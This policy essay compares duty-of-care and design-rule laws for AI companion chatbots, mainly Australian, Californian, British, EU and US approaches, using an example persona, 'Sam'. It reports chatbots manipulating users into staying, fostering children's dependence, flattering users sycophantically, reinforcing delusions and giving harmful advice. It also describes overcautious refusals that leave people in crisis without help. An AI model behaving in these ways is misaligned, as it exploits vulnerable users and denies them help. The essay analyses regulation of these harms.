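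The bill seems to keep the draft's weighing of factors. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's report *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) discusses a separate section, 26A, on matters to take into account, including privacy and cost. The draft's factors are therefore still a useful guide to what "appropriate" action will mean. All of them except privacy closely follow the test in Australia's workplace safety law, so the courts already have experience with most of them.

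Two decisions about the example app show how the factors work: whether to stop Sam from pleading with minors who say goodbye, and whether staff should review every conversation that the crisis detector flags.

| Factor | Pleas when a minor says goodbye | Staff review of every crisis flag |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of harm | Up to 9,350 manipulative replies a week | 1,500 users a week show signs of suicidal planning |
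| Degree of harm | Lost sleep, perhaps dependence | Possible death |
| What the provider knows or ought to know | Published experiments show that the tactic works | The detector has raised a flag |
| Available and suitable measures | Block the reply and say good night | Trained reviewers, who may be too slow |
| Cost | Small, plus some lost use | 54 reviewers |
| Effect on privacy | Little, if software checks Sam's draft | Staff read the chats of 9,985 people flagged by mistake |

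Blocking the pleas is an easy decision because there are thousands of them and the remedy costs little, even though each plea probably does little harm. The provider can't claim ignorance either, because De Freitas and colleagues published their experiments on such replies in 2025. Even a provider that had never read them would fail the test if a competent provider would have known about them.

The provider might object that it would lose thousands of hours of use and some income. Under the draft, the provider considers cost only after assessing the risk and the available measures, and part of the question is whether the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the risk. A measure may therefore be necessary even if it costs somewhat more than it seems to be worth. Losing income that depends on keeping a 15-year-old from going to bed is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate.

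Whether a provider must review every flag is harder to decide. Ten reviewers could check every flag from the stricter detector, and would find 1,050 of the 1,500 people at risk. The more sensitive detector would require another 44 reviewers and find another 300 people a week. If each reviewer cost A$100,000 a year, the provider would pay about A$280 for each additional person found. That is hard to call grossly disproportionate when a life may be at stake, so a large company could not easily refuse on grounds of cost.

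Privacy is a better reason for the provider to keep its two thresholds. Staff would otherwise read the chats of about 9,000 more people a week who showed no signs of suicidal planning, or 30 for each additional person found who did. The draft treats privacy much like cost. The test is what an ordinary reasonable person would expect and whether the intrusion is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Many users would accept a gentler reply from Sam after a false alarm but not a stranger reading their chat. The provider could therefore defend its two thresholds, as long as users flagged at the lower one still get a direct question and a helpline.

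The draft's test also depends on what was practicable at the time. A provider wouldn't breach its duty in 2028 merely because a much better detector appeared in 2030. But it would have to keep checking which precautions are practicable, since one that was too expensive one year may be affordable the next.

### Risk assessments, user tools and complaints

A provider must assess its risks in writing every year and review major design changes that could create new harms, according to *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026). The September draft would require much the same information as the example app's provider included in its pre-launch assessment, plus a record of how long each measure should keep working.

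The main difference is that the eSafety Commissioner could check the assessment. Under the draft, the provider would have to keep each assessment for at least six years and give it to the Commissioner within 30 days of a request. The Commissioner could also prescribe benchmarks for the assessment, and so could require multi-turn tests of crisis conversations without new legislation.

The draft also requires an assessment before the provider gives Sam an expressive voice or moves to a new model. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 would presumably have needed one. The assessment might not have caught the problem, since OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, but the company would have had to write down why it thought the update was safe.

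The act also requires user empowerment tools, which let people control how a service's features work. On social media, the most visible will be a switch for turning off algorithmic feeds. The draft let the minister decide which services must provide which tools. For companion apps, useful tools would include a switch that controls whether Sam can message users first and a page where users can inspect and delete its memory. These tools only work if people choose to use them, so they would do little for someone who is already attached and doesn't want to change anything.

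The draft would have required certain classes of service to run complaint and dispute processes open to all Australians. The final deal added an external complaints body, which Stan describes as a faster route than the courts. It could help the mother whose son followed Sam's advice to hide skipped meals, if the provider ignored her or insisted the reply was harmless. To judge her complaint, the body would need the conversation and the model version that produced it, so the provider would have to preserve both.

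### Penalties and the right to sue

Under the September draft, the eSafety Commissioner can respond to a breach by issuing a formal warning, ordering the provider to take specific action, or seeking a civil penalty in court. An order would probably be the most useful against a chatbot, since it could require the provider to fix a classifier or withdraw a persona. The Commissioner can also publish guidelines, which a small company will need to understand what the general duty means for its product.

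The Senate committee's report lists "sock puppet identities" among the bill's provisions on research and data access. These would presumably let people test a service through invented accounts. When eSafety investigated four companion apps in 2025, it relied on the companies' own answers. An investigator posing as a 14-year-old could instead see what the chatbot writes.

The draft set the maximum fine for the most serious breaches at 60,000 "penalty units". At A$364 a unit, that is A$21.84 million, which matches the figure from Lander & Rogers, an Australian law firm. A court can fine a company five times as much, or about A$109 million. The Greens' deal raised the ceiling to 5% of global revenue. If the maximum is now the greater of A$109 million and 5% of revenue, the change affects only companies with revenue above about A$2.2 billion. A companion app with A$20 million in revenue already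 faced a maximum fine of more than five times its yearly revenue.

Wells defended the new ceiling as a middle course between Canada's 3% and the European Union's 6%, and noted that European courts usually impose only part of the maximum. The size of a fine will matter less to a start-up nearing bankruptcy, which can't pay it, than to Google or OpenAI. The threat of an order to switch off a feature may influence such a start-up more than a fine would.

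The right to sue lets injured users bring a claim without relying on the regulator. Taylor (2026), in *Digital duty of care laws*, writes that it could give Australians a clearer way to claim for recognised psychological harm connected with addictive features or harmful content. Courts usually distinguish recognised harm, meaning a diagnosable condition, from ordinary distress, so a user who was heartbroken when a companion changed might not have a claim unless they developed a condition such as depression.

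A statutory duty would spare claimants from having to persuade a court that a chatbot company owes its users any care, but they would still have to prove that the breach caused the injury. In the Raine case, OpenAI argues that Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT, and an Australian defendant could make a similar argument. Group actions could help where a faulty feature hurt many people slightly, though each person's injury would still need proof.

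In *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, Johnson and Ambrose (2026) told the Senate inquiry in October that a private right to sue leads to frivolous lawsuits. They represent an American technology think tank that generally favours narrow rules. Defending even a weak case is expensive for a company as small as Nomi, which had seven employees in 2025. But the external complaints body should settle many smaller disputes more cheaply, and a family whose child has died shouldn't have to wait for a regulator to find time for the case.

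Under the September draft, the duty starts 12 months after royal assent, the formal step that turns a bill into an act, so it will take effect in late 2027 at the earliest. According to Stan, the act will replace the industry codes that now restrict explicit material. The draft also repeals the Basic Online Safety Expectations. It repeals the codes on the day the duty starts, so chatbot providers would have to follow them until then. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the new act if his party wins the 2028 election, by which time it may have been in force for only months.

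### Features designed for social media

The September draft lists five design features: recommendations based on a user's account, endless feeds, counts of reactions to a post, material that disappears after a time, and features available only to logged-in users. The drafters evidently had Instagram and TikTok in mind. Sam has no follower counts or disappearing posts. The draft doesn't list the features that make a companion hard to leave, such as its persona, its memory and the messages it sends after a silence.

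Some of the definitions cover chatbots unintentionally. The definition of an endless feed includes one that grows in response to the user's input, which describes any chat window. A recommendation is material that the service selects using information linked to the account, which could include a helpline card chosen for the user's country. A rule against such features would restrict some of the most useful parts of the app but would not cover a chatbot's pleas to keep chatting that keep a child awake.

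The list can be read as open-ended, because the draft says that design features "include" these five. eSafety could argue that Sam's notifications are a design feature and that the provider must protect children from the resulting harm. The October amendment makes that argument less necessary because it deals with dependence directly. eSafety could remove much of the remaining doubt by naming persona, memory and chatbot-initiated messages in its guidelines.

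Adults have much less protection from the same designs. For an adult, a safe environment means protection from listed kinds of seriously harmful material and conduct, and the list doesn't include dependence on a chatbot. If Sam hints at a secret when a man in his sixties says good night, the man appears to have no protection unless the reply also contains something listed. The draft's exception for lawful private communications between consenting adults wouldn't help the provider much, because Sam isn't an adult.

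Two general requirements in the draft could narrow this gap. The first requires providers to manage design features "appropriately" and is not limited to children's accounts. The second requires them to assess all reasonably foreseeable risks and take effective measures in response. Read broadly, both would cover an app that manipulates adults. But UTS (2026), an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney, doubted that the second requirement would reach that far, because the draft's central concept of a safe online environment is so narrow. The analysis concerned risks to democracy and fundamental rights, but the same reasoning applies to adult dependence.

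A lighter duty towards adults is defensible because the evidence of harm to adults in general is weak. But Parliament could have protected adults from chatbots that manipulate them into staying when they say goodbye, without restricting whom or what they grow fond of.

### Objections that the duty is too narrow or too broad

The Senate committee tabled its report on 20 November, five days before the final vote. It covers support for stronger regulation and complaints about the clarity of the duty, the regulatory burden, and the privacy of age checks. It also considers the two questions that matter most for companion apps, wider protection against harmful design and the different standards for children and adults, which Parliament kept.

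UTS criticised the September draft as too narrow compared with the European Union's Digital Services Act, which makes the largest platforms consider risks to elections, media freedom and fundamental rights. It thought a broader duty was very unlikely because conservative parties were already attacking the bill on free-speech grounds. For chatbots, the more pressing omissions are narrower risks, such as reinforcing delusions in adults. Parliament could cover these without turning the act into a general law on platforms and democracy.

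The opposition thought the duty was far too broad. In *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, the Liberal Party of Australia objected to weak safeguards for journalism and to the minister's power over what Australians may see online. Angus Taylor later called the bill "a blank check for political censorship", and Senator Sarah Henderson said it relied on "undefined concepts of harm". The US ambassador, David Brat, argued that vaguely defined harms and large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech, and that the law would burden American companies more than their competitors.

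The government had already addressed part of this criticism by removing the minister's power to add harms and introducing a list of excluded material, including journalism, entertainment, academic research and public health information. Wells said that the definition of content hostile to women targets material that pushes violence and harassment at children, not opinions about feminism. Her answer to the companies was, "If you build it, you should be responsible for its risks." Albanese likewise said that the law places responsibility on platforms.

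Henderson's complaint is only partly right, because the act defines most harms by listing them. The open category for serious harm to children is vague, but a closed list would have missed simulated intimacy, which nobody had included in September. Brat's objection about incentives is stronger. A company that faces a huge fine for leaving something up and no fine for removing it will remove too much.

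The free-speech argument is weaker for a companion app than for a social network, because blocking one of Sam's replies doesn't silence a person. But users can still lose useful replies. For example, a man who uses illegal drugs might ask which combinations are most dangerous, and a cautious provider could have Sam refuse because the act covers encouragement of drug use. The exclusion for harm reduction should protect an honest answer. It is less clear whether the exclusion for entertainment, which gives film and television as examples, also covers a crime story that an adult writes with a chatbot. eSafety should settle this before the duty starts, because otherwise providers will refuse such requests.

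Johnson and Ambrose also warned that the regulator's enforcement powers could threaten encryption. That risk is greater for messaging between people than for a companion app, whose server has to read each message to answer it.

### Canada's duty to act responsibly

Canada's Bill C-34 places a duty to act responsibly on chatbot services. An earlier bill, C-63 of 2024, used the same phrase for a duty on social media services, but it lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Under C-63, acting responsibly meant taking adequate measures to reduce users' exposure to seven kinds of harmful content. Whether measures were adequate depended partly on the size of the service and its operator's financial and technical capacity.

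Under Australia's September draft, a provider would have to work out whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as shared material or fits an older category written for websites. Because the Canadian text names chatbot services, a provider there could put that effort into addressing the risks.

"Responsibly" sounds broader than "a safe online environment", but the word alone doesn't determine which harms count. One of C-63's seven categories was content that induces a child to harm themselves. Such a list would cover the worst replies in a crisis, but not a plea at bedtime or an adult's delusion. For a companion app, any such duty should be judged by whether it covers the relationship the product creates, as Australia's October amendment does for children.

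### Britain's gap for one-to-one chatbots

Britain's Online Safety Act became law in 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, and Parliament designed it mainly for services where people see one another's posts. It covers "user-to-user" services, search engines and providers of pornography. Covered services must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and those that children are likely to use must also protect them from material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

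These rules cover chatbot services that let users share the characters they create, as Character.AI does. A chatbot that searches many websites may count as a search service, and one that produces pornographic images must keep children from seeing them. Ofcom confirmed in November 2024 that the act applies to generative AI in these cases.

Sam would probably fit none of these categories, because the provider wrote the persona and no other user sees the girl's conversation with it. The product could therefore encourage a child to harm herself without falling under the duties that would apply if another teenager had posted the same words on a forum. A provider could also leave the act's scope by removing a button for sharing characters, without making private conversations any safer.

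In February 2026, after an outcry over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, the British government said it would close this gap by requiring all chatbot providers to meet the act's duties on illegal content. Those duties would cover some of the worst failures, because encouraging suicide or serious self-harm is a crime in Britain. But many such offences depend on a person's intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when a model writes the words. Ofcom would need a test based on what the chatbot wrote and what precautions the provider took.

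Duties on illegal content would also not address most emotional dependence. It is not a crime for Sam to tell the girl that it will be lonely without her. To cover such replies, Britain would need to extend the act's protections for children to one-to-one chatbots and add a harm like the one Australia added in October.

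## How specific design duties compare with a general duty of care

Suppose the first version of the example app forgot every conversation overnight and never messaged users first. Its provider now wants to give Sam a lasting memory and let it start conversations. Under a specific design duty, the provider would look for a rule about memory or notifications and, if there was none, go ahead. Under a general duty of care, it would have to identify the harm the features might foreseeably cause and take reasonable steps to prevent it.

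California's SB 243 is an example of specific design duties, and Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act is an example of a general duty of care, although neither is a pure one. SB 243 leaves providers to write their own suicide protocols, and the Australian act lists most of the harms it covers.

### The two laws side by side

The table uses SB 243 as it stands until the end of 2026, before Adam's Law replaces its provisions on minors.

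| | SB 243 | Australian act |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider must do | Add the named safeguards | Assess foreseeable risks and take appropriate action |
| Who decides what is enough | Mostly the legislature | The provider first, then eSafety or a court |
| Proof of breach | A named safeguard is missing or inadequate | The provider's precautions were inadequate for the risk |
| New features | No new duty until legislators write one | The provider must assess major changes |
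| Adults' protection | Crisis protocol, and an AI notice if they could be misled | Listed serious harms, but not dependence |
| Cost to small providers | Mostly cheap safeguards | A yearly assessment, plus precautions that depend partly on cost |
| Remedies for injured users | Lawsuit, with at least $1,000 per violation | Lawsuit or external complaints body |

Who decides which safety measures are sufficient matters most when the evidence is weak. California's legislature required a break reminder every three hours without good evidence that it works, and a provider can't replace it with a better measure, such as having the companion character end a story late at night. Under a general duty of care, a provider could drop a reminder that had failed in the provider's own trial. But it could also choose whichever measure reduced use of its product the least and defend that choice with a weak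 study.

Breach of a general duty is harder to prove. According to Called It's *Australia chatbot liability* (2026), which relays another news site's reading of the bill, the government's explanatory memorandum says that a single harmful interaction doesn't by itself prove a breach. This is sensible because even if Sam had passed 3,000 test conversations, it might still mishandle about 78 crisis conversations a year, and no provider could comply if each failure were a breach. A claimant would have to show that the system was inadequate, for example because the provider had never tested a whole conversation.

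A general duty also has fixed costs, which fall hardest on small companies. If a yearly assessment with proper tests cost $200,000, that would be 20 cents per weekly user for the example app, but $20 per user for an app with 10,000 users. Nonnecke replies that the standard is reasonableness, so courts are unlikely to expect as much of a start-up as of a very large company. This is a good answer for expensive measures such as overnight reviewers, but a weaker one for basic crisis care, because a small company's chatbot can hurt a user as badly as a large one's. A company that can't afford to handle crises safely should offer a narrower product.

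Australian users may have the better remedies. *Called It* reports that courts can award damages for emotional distress, or order a company to stop its conduct or apologise. If that is right, a claimant may not need a diagnosed condition, although Taylor's reference to recognised psychological harm might suggest otherwise. Claimants would have until their 21st birthday or six years after the harm, whichever is later, so a child hurt at 12 would have up to nine years to sue.

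### Adding memory and messages that Sam starts

SB 243 has no rule on memory or unprompted messages, the example app's two new features. Adding memory could bring a simpler chatbot under the law, since the definition requires a relationship that lasts over several interactions. But Sam's provider would need only the same notices and crisis protocol as before. It wouldn't have to check whether Sam still handles a crisis well when its memory holds a month of a user's hopeless messages. It also wouldn't break any rule in SB 243 if Sam wrote every afternoon to 20,000 minors who hadn't opened the app.

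Companies have a commercial reason to design chatbots that message users first. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) cites leaked documents indicating that Meta trained its chatbots to do this in order to "improve re-engagement and user retention".

The assessment rules that Smalley describes would require the Australian provider to review both changes. For memory, it could cite safeguards such as labelling the model's guesses and letting them expire. For messages to minors, it would have to consider the October amendment on simulated intimacy. It should also assess the effect on adults, but eSafety would have a weaker case against a provider that did nothing about adult dependence.

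Later legislation can close gaps in specific rules. Adam's Law requires both features to be off by default for children from 1 July 2027, eighteen months after SB 243 took effect. From then on, Californian children will have clearer protection than Australian children, because providers won't be able to argue that a daily greeting doesn't foster dependence.

With such precise duties, legislators may write the wrong design into law. New York's limit on memory could stop an app from keeping the notes that help it recognise a crisis. The EFF, an American digital rights group, objects similarly to the CHATBOT Act, a federal bill that would create family accounts with stored conversations. It argues that Congress shouldn't require every company to build the same monitoring system while families are still working out what role AI should play.

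A general duty adapts more easily than specific design duties. Parliament of Australia's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety* records evidence to a committee that such a duty can deal with "technologies and harms not yet dreamed of". The act that eventually passed is only partly this adaptable. It can cover a new feature that causes a listed harm, but Parliament had to add simulated intimacy to the list before the act clearly covered it.

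### Which safeguards each law requires

In the next table, "inferred" marks an interpretation of how the law would probably apply. For Australia, these interpretations are based on the September draft and reports of the final act. Guidance from eSafety or a court decision could change the inferred entries.

| Safeguard | SB 243 | Australian act |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis protocol with referral to help | Yes | Probably, as a precaution (inferred) |
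| Break reminder every three hours | For known minors | Only if it reduces a listed harm (inferred) |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | For known minors, and for adults who could be misled | Possibly, for children (inferred) |
| Measures against sexually explicit images for minors | For known minors | Yes |
| Measures against written sexual role-play with minors | Unclear (inferred) | Probably (inferred) |
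| Yearly written risk assessment | No | Yes |
| Measures against simulated intimacy that fosters a child's dependence | No | Yes |
| Limits on messages Sam starts with minors | No | Probably, if they foster dependence (inferred) |
| Memory that users can inspect and delete | No | Possibly, as a user tool (inferred) |
| Multi-turn crisis tests before release | No | Probably (inferred) |
| No pleas when an adult says goodbye | No | Unclear (inferred) |
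| Measures against reinforcing an adult's delusions | No | Unclear (inferred) |
| Notice before a model change | No | Unclear (inferred) |
| Deletion of chats when the company closes | No | Unclear (inferred) |

Neither law clearly requires the last four safeguards, which mainly protect adults or people already attached to a companion. Privacy law may require companies to delete some data, but Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that this protection can be uncertain when a company sells its assets.

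The Australian act covers more safeguards than the Californian law, but it is less clear about what providers must do. The girl's parents could look up whether Californian law entitles her to a break reminder. In Australia, they would have to wait for eSafety or a court to decide whether a provider must limit Sam's messages.

### The argument from intimacy and power

Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) argue in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* that neither a list of safeguards nor a list of harms is enough. They divide existing rules into three kinds: "locks and blocks", such as age checks and content filters; measures against unhealthy relationships; and accountability measures, such as reports to a regulator. They want all three, but think that even together these would not address the main problem.

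Fraser and colleagues start by observing that people respond socially to a machine that uses language and plays a familiar role, even when they know it is a machine. Companies profit from this attachment through longer use, subscriptions and personal data, while users, families and public services bear most of the costs. Fraser and colleagues compare this to pollution. The incentives are enough to produce harm even if no one at the company intends it.

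A company that controls millions of people's AI companions gains power over those people. Replika's owner changed how users' romantic partners behaved without warning, and Character.AI sold intimate conversations. Many areas of law, including employment and trusts, impose duties on people who benefit from others' reliance. Fraser and colleagues conclude that chatbot providers should have a general duty to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests. A rule against one manipulative feature doesn't change the company's power or incentives, so the company can look for another feature with the same effect.

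This is a persuasive case for a duty that covers conduct lawmakers haven't anticipated. It also explains why adults need protection, since a company's power over a user doesn't end when the user turns 18. But it doesn't establish how often providers misuse their power. Fraser and colleagues didn't measure harm, and they acknowledge that companions often complement human relationships.

A duty to act in users' "best interests" also goes much further than reasonable care. If a widower enjoys talking to a companion chatbot for two hours every night, the provider might have to decide whether he would be better off at a club. That would give the company more influence over his life, when the duty is meant to give it less. According to Tech Policy Press, law professor Gaia Bernstein has suggested a duty of loyalty. This would fit better if it meant only that a provider may not exploit users' attachment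 for its own benefit. The provider could then let the man talk as long as he liked, but could not have the chatbot plead with him to stay.

Fraser and colleagues expect companies to press for exact rules. They say this pressure narrowed Britain's planned duty of care into specific requirements that protect a company from liability if it meets them. They would keep targeted rules for known risks, but a company that followed them all could still breach the general duty. Courts could limit that duty through reasonableness and unconscionability, a doctrine that stops one party from exploiting another's special weakness. They leave the details to later work, so a legislator couldn't yet turn the proposal into a statute. Australia's act, passed seven months later, is narrower than the duty they describe because it relies on listed harms.

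### Hong Wu's analysis of European law

The European Union has no general duty of care for companion apps, but several of its laws apply to them: the AI Act, the Medical Devices Regulation, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act and the revised Product Liability Directive. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI* (2026), these laws are based on individual rights and product safety. Hong Wu, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that they are a poor fit for harm that grows out of a relationship.

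Wu identifies three mismatches, one of which is between rights and relationships. The girl talking to Sam, for example, may have agreed to its use of her data and may be able to delete that data, so the provider could respect each of her data rights while she gradually stops seeing her friends.

The law often treats vulnerability as a fixed trait, such as being a child or having a disability. But a healthy adult can become vulnerable after a bereavement or from months of using a chatbot, and an age check at sign-up can't detect that.

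Finally, product law is a poor fit for continuing care because it mainly considers whether something was safe when the company put it on the market. Sam's behaviour towards a user depends on what the user has told it since then, so it may be safe on the first evening but not on the sixtieth.

Other European researchers have identified similar gaps. Mindy Nunez Duffourc, a private law scholar at Maastricht University, says in a statement from TU Dresden (2025) that AI characters are "slipping through the gaps in existing product safety regulations". The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, observes that the AI Act's prohibited practices focus on workplaces and schools and leave out the intimate settings where people form relationships with AI companions.

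Wu distinguishes four types of companion AI, only one of which is a medical device, and doesn't propose to treat every companion as a doctor. The proposed duty would arise from a user's serious need and fall mainly on the company that operates the app. Other companies in the supply chain would have lesser duties. In the example app, Sam's provider would bear most of the responsibility and the model's supplier less. This division makes sense because, of the two, only the provider holds the girl's memory file.

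Wu would introduce the duty by interpreting existing law, which would be quicker than passing a new act. Human rights law already requires governments to protect people in some circumstances, and product laws contain broad safety standards that courts could interpret in light of a duty of care. However, providers would struggle to predict what such an interpretation required of them. A duty triggered by serious need also requires the provider to notice that need, and the example app's detector misses 150 people with signs of suicidal planning every week.

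### The American case for a duty and the case against it

No US federal law specifically requires companies to test chatbots for child safety, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out on 30 November 2026. The group wants Congress to require companies that develop or deploy chatbots to prevent and reduce reasonably foreseeable harm to minors. These companies would have to demonstrate reasonable care by running child safety evaluations and publishing the results.

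The group argues against relying on voluntary promises, citing a finding that large AI companies had kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. It also says a duty would probably have led OpenAI to catch the weaknesses in ChatGPT for Teens before launch. That is speculative, since OpenAI already ran crisis tests and a legal duty doesn't make a test more accurate. Publishing test results would help more, because outsiders could see whether crisis referrals had fallen from one version to the next.

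Nonnecke, who works for the same group, compares chatbots to cars and toys, whose industries have remained profitable under decades of safety law. This comparison counters the claim that regulation would destroy innovation, but it doesn't show that a general duty is better than specific rules. American car safety law relies largely on detailed federal standards, so the example supports specific rules at least as much as a general duty.

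Ambrose, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argues for targeted safeguards. She thinks duties of care are too vague, and expects them to produce frivolous lawsuits and lead companies to block useful conversations about mental health, eating disorders or sexuality. She supports crisis referral of the kind SB 243 requires, parental controls, and an optional signal from a child's device that tells apps the user is a minor. She also praises a Utah law that requires mental health chatbots to be developed with licensed therapists. But she opposes compulsory break reminders, time limits and bans on sycophancy.

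Ambrose is right that "sycophancy" is difficult to define in a statute, since users differ on what counts as politeness and what counts as flattery. Her argument that users prefer sycophantic models is weaker, because users who tried OpenAI's sycophantic update liked it too, and the company still had to withdraw it. A ban on flattery would be crude, but a general duty could require the provider to test whether Sam endorses a delusion, without setting a limit on compliments.

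The larger difficulty with Ambrose's approach is that the rules would come late. She wants them to address documented harms, but researchers usually document a harm after people have suffered it, and legislators then need time to act. De Freitas and colleagues published their evidence on manipulative goodbyes in 2025, and SB 243, signed that October, doesn't mention such goodbyes.

### Vagueness, over-restriction and hindsight

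A provider can't tell for certain from the words "appropriate action" whether to store the girl's remark about school. Guidance can reduce this uncertainty. eSafety could publish a model assessment for companion apps and say how many test conversations it expects before a new memory feature goes live. Industry codes could add technical detail and change more quickly than an act of Parliament. Design duties can be vague too, as the dispute over what counts as "continuing" use under SB 243 shows.

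The more exact a regulator's guidance on a general duty becomes, the more the duty resembles the list of rules it was supposed to improve on. The regulator can avoid this by describing the result it wants and giving examples, while letting providers use another method if they can show that it works equally well.

Over-restriction is more dangerous in chatbots that people use when they are in distress. If the provider feared a fine and set Sam to end every flagged conversation, Sam would cut off the 1,350 people a week whom the detector had flagged correctly.

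The usual reply is that regulation will be proportionate, and the Australian Government promised in May 2026 that its own would be "risk-based and proportionate". That promise would mean little when a user is in crisis unless eSafety treated a chatbot's abrupt refusal as a possible harm as well as a precaution. Otherwise a provider would face a penalty for saying too much but not for leaving someone without help.

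In the United States, a duty to keep children from harmful content would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Ambrose thinks a government that decides which content harms children is likely to violate the amendment. A duty that covers notifications and memory seems less vulnerable to this challenge than one that covers topics, although companies could argue that some design choices are also speech.

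Hindsight makes it easy to condemn a reasonable decision. The girl's remark that nobody would notice her absence is ambiguous on the night she writes it. If she later came to harm, a court would read the remark knowing that, and the warning would seem obvious. The Australian Government's September draft addressed this problem by basing the judgment on what was practicable at the time. A dated assessment explaining why the provider chose its threshold would also help the court see how the decision looked then.

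These replies reduce a judge's hindsight bias but can't remove it. A regulator is less exposed to this bias because it can inspect the detector before anyone has been hurt. The objection therefore counts more against damages claims than against enforcement by eSafety.

### The Garcia case and liability in court

An injured person may be able to sue even where neither kind of statute exists. In the best-known American example, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after a long romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot.

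One of her main claims was that the app had a design defect. Under one common test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk of harm and not using it made the product unreasonably unsafe. For the example app, a claimant could compare a Sam that pleads when a child says goodbye with one that says good night. The second design costs little to build and already exists in other apps, so the provider would struggle to argue that it is impractical. Negligence is a related claim that focuses more on whether the company acted carefully than on whether the product was defective.

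Character.AI argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech and that the app wasn't a product. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She was not prepared, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also allowed the product liability claims to the extent that they concerned defects in the app, such as the failure to confirm users' ages, rather than ideas in the chatbot's output.

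Judge Conway was deciding only whether the case could go ahead if Garcia's allegations were true. She didn't find that the app was defective or that it caused the death. Some accounts make the ruling sound broader. AI Standard of Care's *AI Companion Chatbot & Mental Health App Liability*, for example, states that courts ruled in 2025 that AI chatbots are products subject to strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, which left other courts without a verdict to follow.

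An injured user generally has to prove harm, a missing precaution and a causal link between them, according to CEPA, an American think tank that compared liability law in several jurisdictions. Causation is particularly hard to prove for suicide, which usually has several causes. Courts have also traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's suicide, though they make exceptions.

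Suppose that 20 of every 10,000 people in crisis come to serious harm within a month when a chatbot gives them safe replies, and 30 do when its replies are harmful. The chatbot would then be responsible for ten of the 30 injuries. But each of the 30 families could show only a one-in-three chance that the harmful replies caused the injury, and civil courts normally require more than one in two. Without other evidence, all 30 families could lose. To win on statistics alone, they would have to show that harmful replies more than doubled the risk.

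Chat logs may provide better evidence in an individual case, for example if a chatbot talked a user out of asking for help. But the logs belong to the company, and a family may have to sue to see them. Fraser and colleagues suggest that coroners record chatbot use, which could show over time how often it is connected with suicide.

A statute can make parts of a claim easier to prove. *Called It* reports that an Australian claimant will have to show that the provider's breach "substantially contributed" to the harm, so the chatbot presumably needn't be the only cause. eSafety, the Australian regulator, doesn't have to prove that the breach injured anyone. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, covers software and medically recognised psychological harm. It also lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases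 where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

Lawsuits remain valuable because they can compensate families and reveal internal documents, but Garcia could sue only after her son had died.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act without a new chatbot law or an injured claimant. It can challenge unfair practices and deceptive ones, such as presenting a companion chatbot as human. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

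This test resembles a general duty of care and protects adults as well as children. It would probably cover a chatbot that encouraged self-harm, because risks to health count as substantial injury. Emotional dependence would be harder to cover, because the FTC's long-standing policy is that emotional effects alone don't ordinarily make a practice unfair. If Sam kept a man talking for another 82 seconds after he said good night, the agency might need evidence of lost sleep, lost money or illness.

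In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children, and how they make money from engagement. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they didn't accuse any company of breaking the law. Leading members of both parties on the House Energy and Commerce Committee welcomed the inquiry, according to Reason's *Lawmakers want to shield kids from AI chatbots* (2025). Ambrose told the magazine that the inquiry focused only on negative effects. Her criticism has some force, because the FTC must weigh a practice's benefits before it can call the practice unfair.

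The FTC's power has other limits. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first unfair practice, so it typically obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates that order. Injured users can't sue under the FTC Act, and the agency's priorities may change with its leadership. The FTC can fill some of the gaps in state laws, but a provider would learn less from a few settlements than from a statute with good guidance.

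### A general duty with a required minimum

Legislators can combine the two approaches. The researcher Rys Farthing told the Australian committee that regulation of specific content and a duty of care "can go hand in hand". The SAFE KIDS Act, a US federal bill, would require chatbot providers to assess and reduce risks to children before launch, before major updates and once a year, according to *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots* (2026) from Senator Curtis's office. It would also require safeguards against serious harms such as suicide and self-harm.

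The legal effect of the named safeguards matters as much as the choice of safeguards. If adopting them gives a provider complete legal protection, as Fraser and colleagues say happened in Britain, it has little reason to do more, but if courts disregard them, a small provider gains no certainty by adopting them. A middle course would make the safeguards compulsory and treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, which a regulator or claimant could rebut. A provider that had passed its crisis tests would start with an advantage, but would lose it if it had then ignored thirty complaints about the same dangerous reply.

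The minimum set of specific duties should contain only measures that are inexpensive, easy to check and unlikely to do harm. For every companion app, that could mean a tested crisis protocol, a truthful answer when a user sincerely asks whether the chatbot is human, no attempt to stop a user from leaving after they say goodbye, and a way to report dangerous replies. General-purpose chatbots should meet the same minimum when people use them for companionship. Break reminders should be left out until someone shows that they work.

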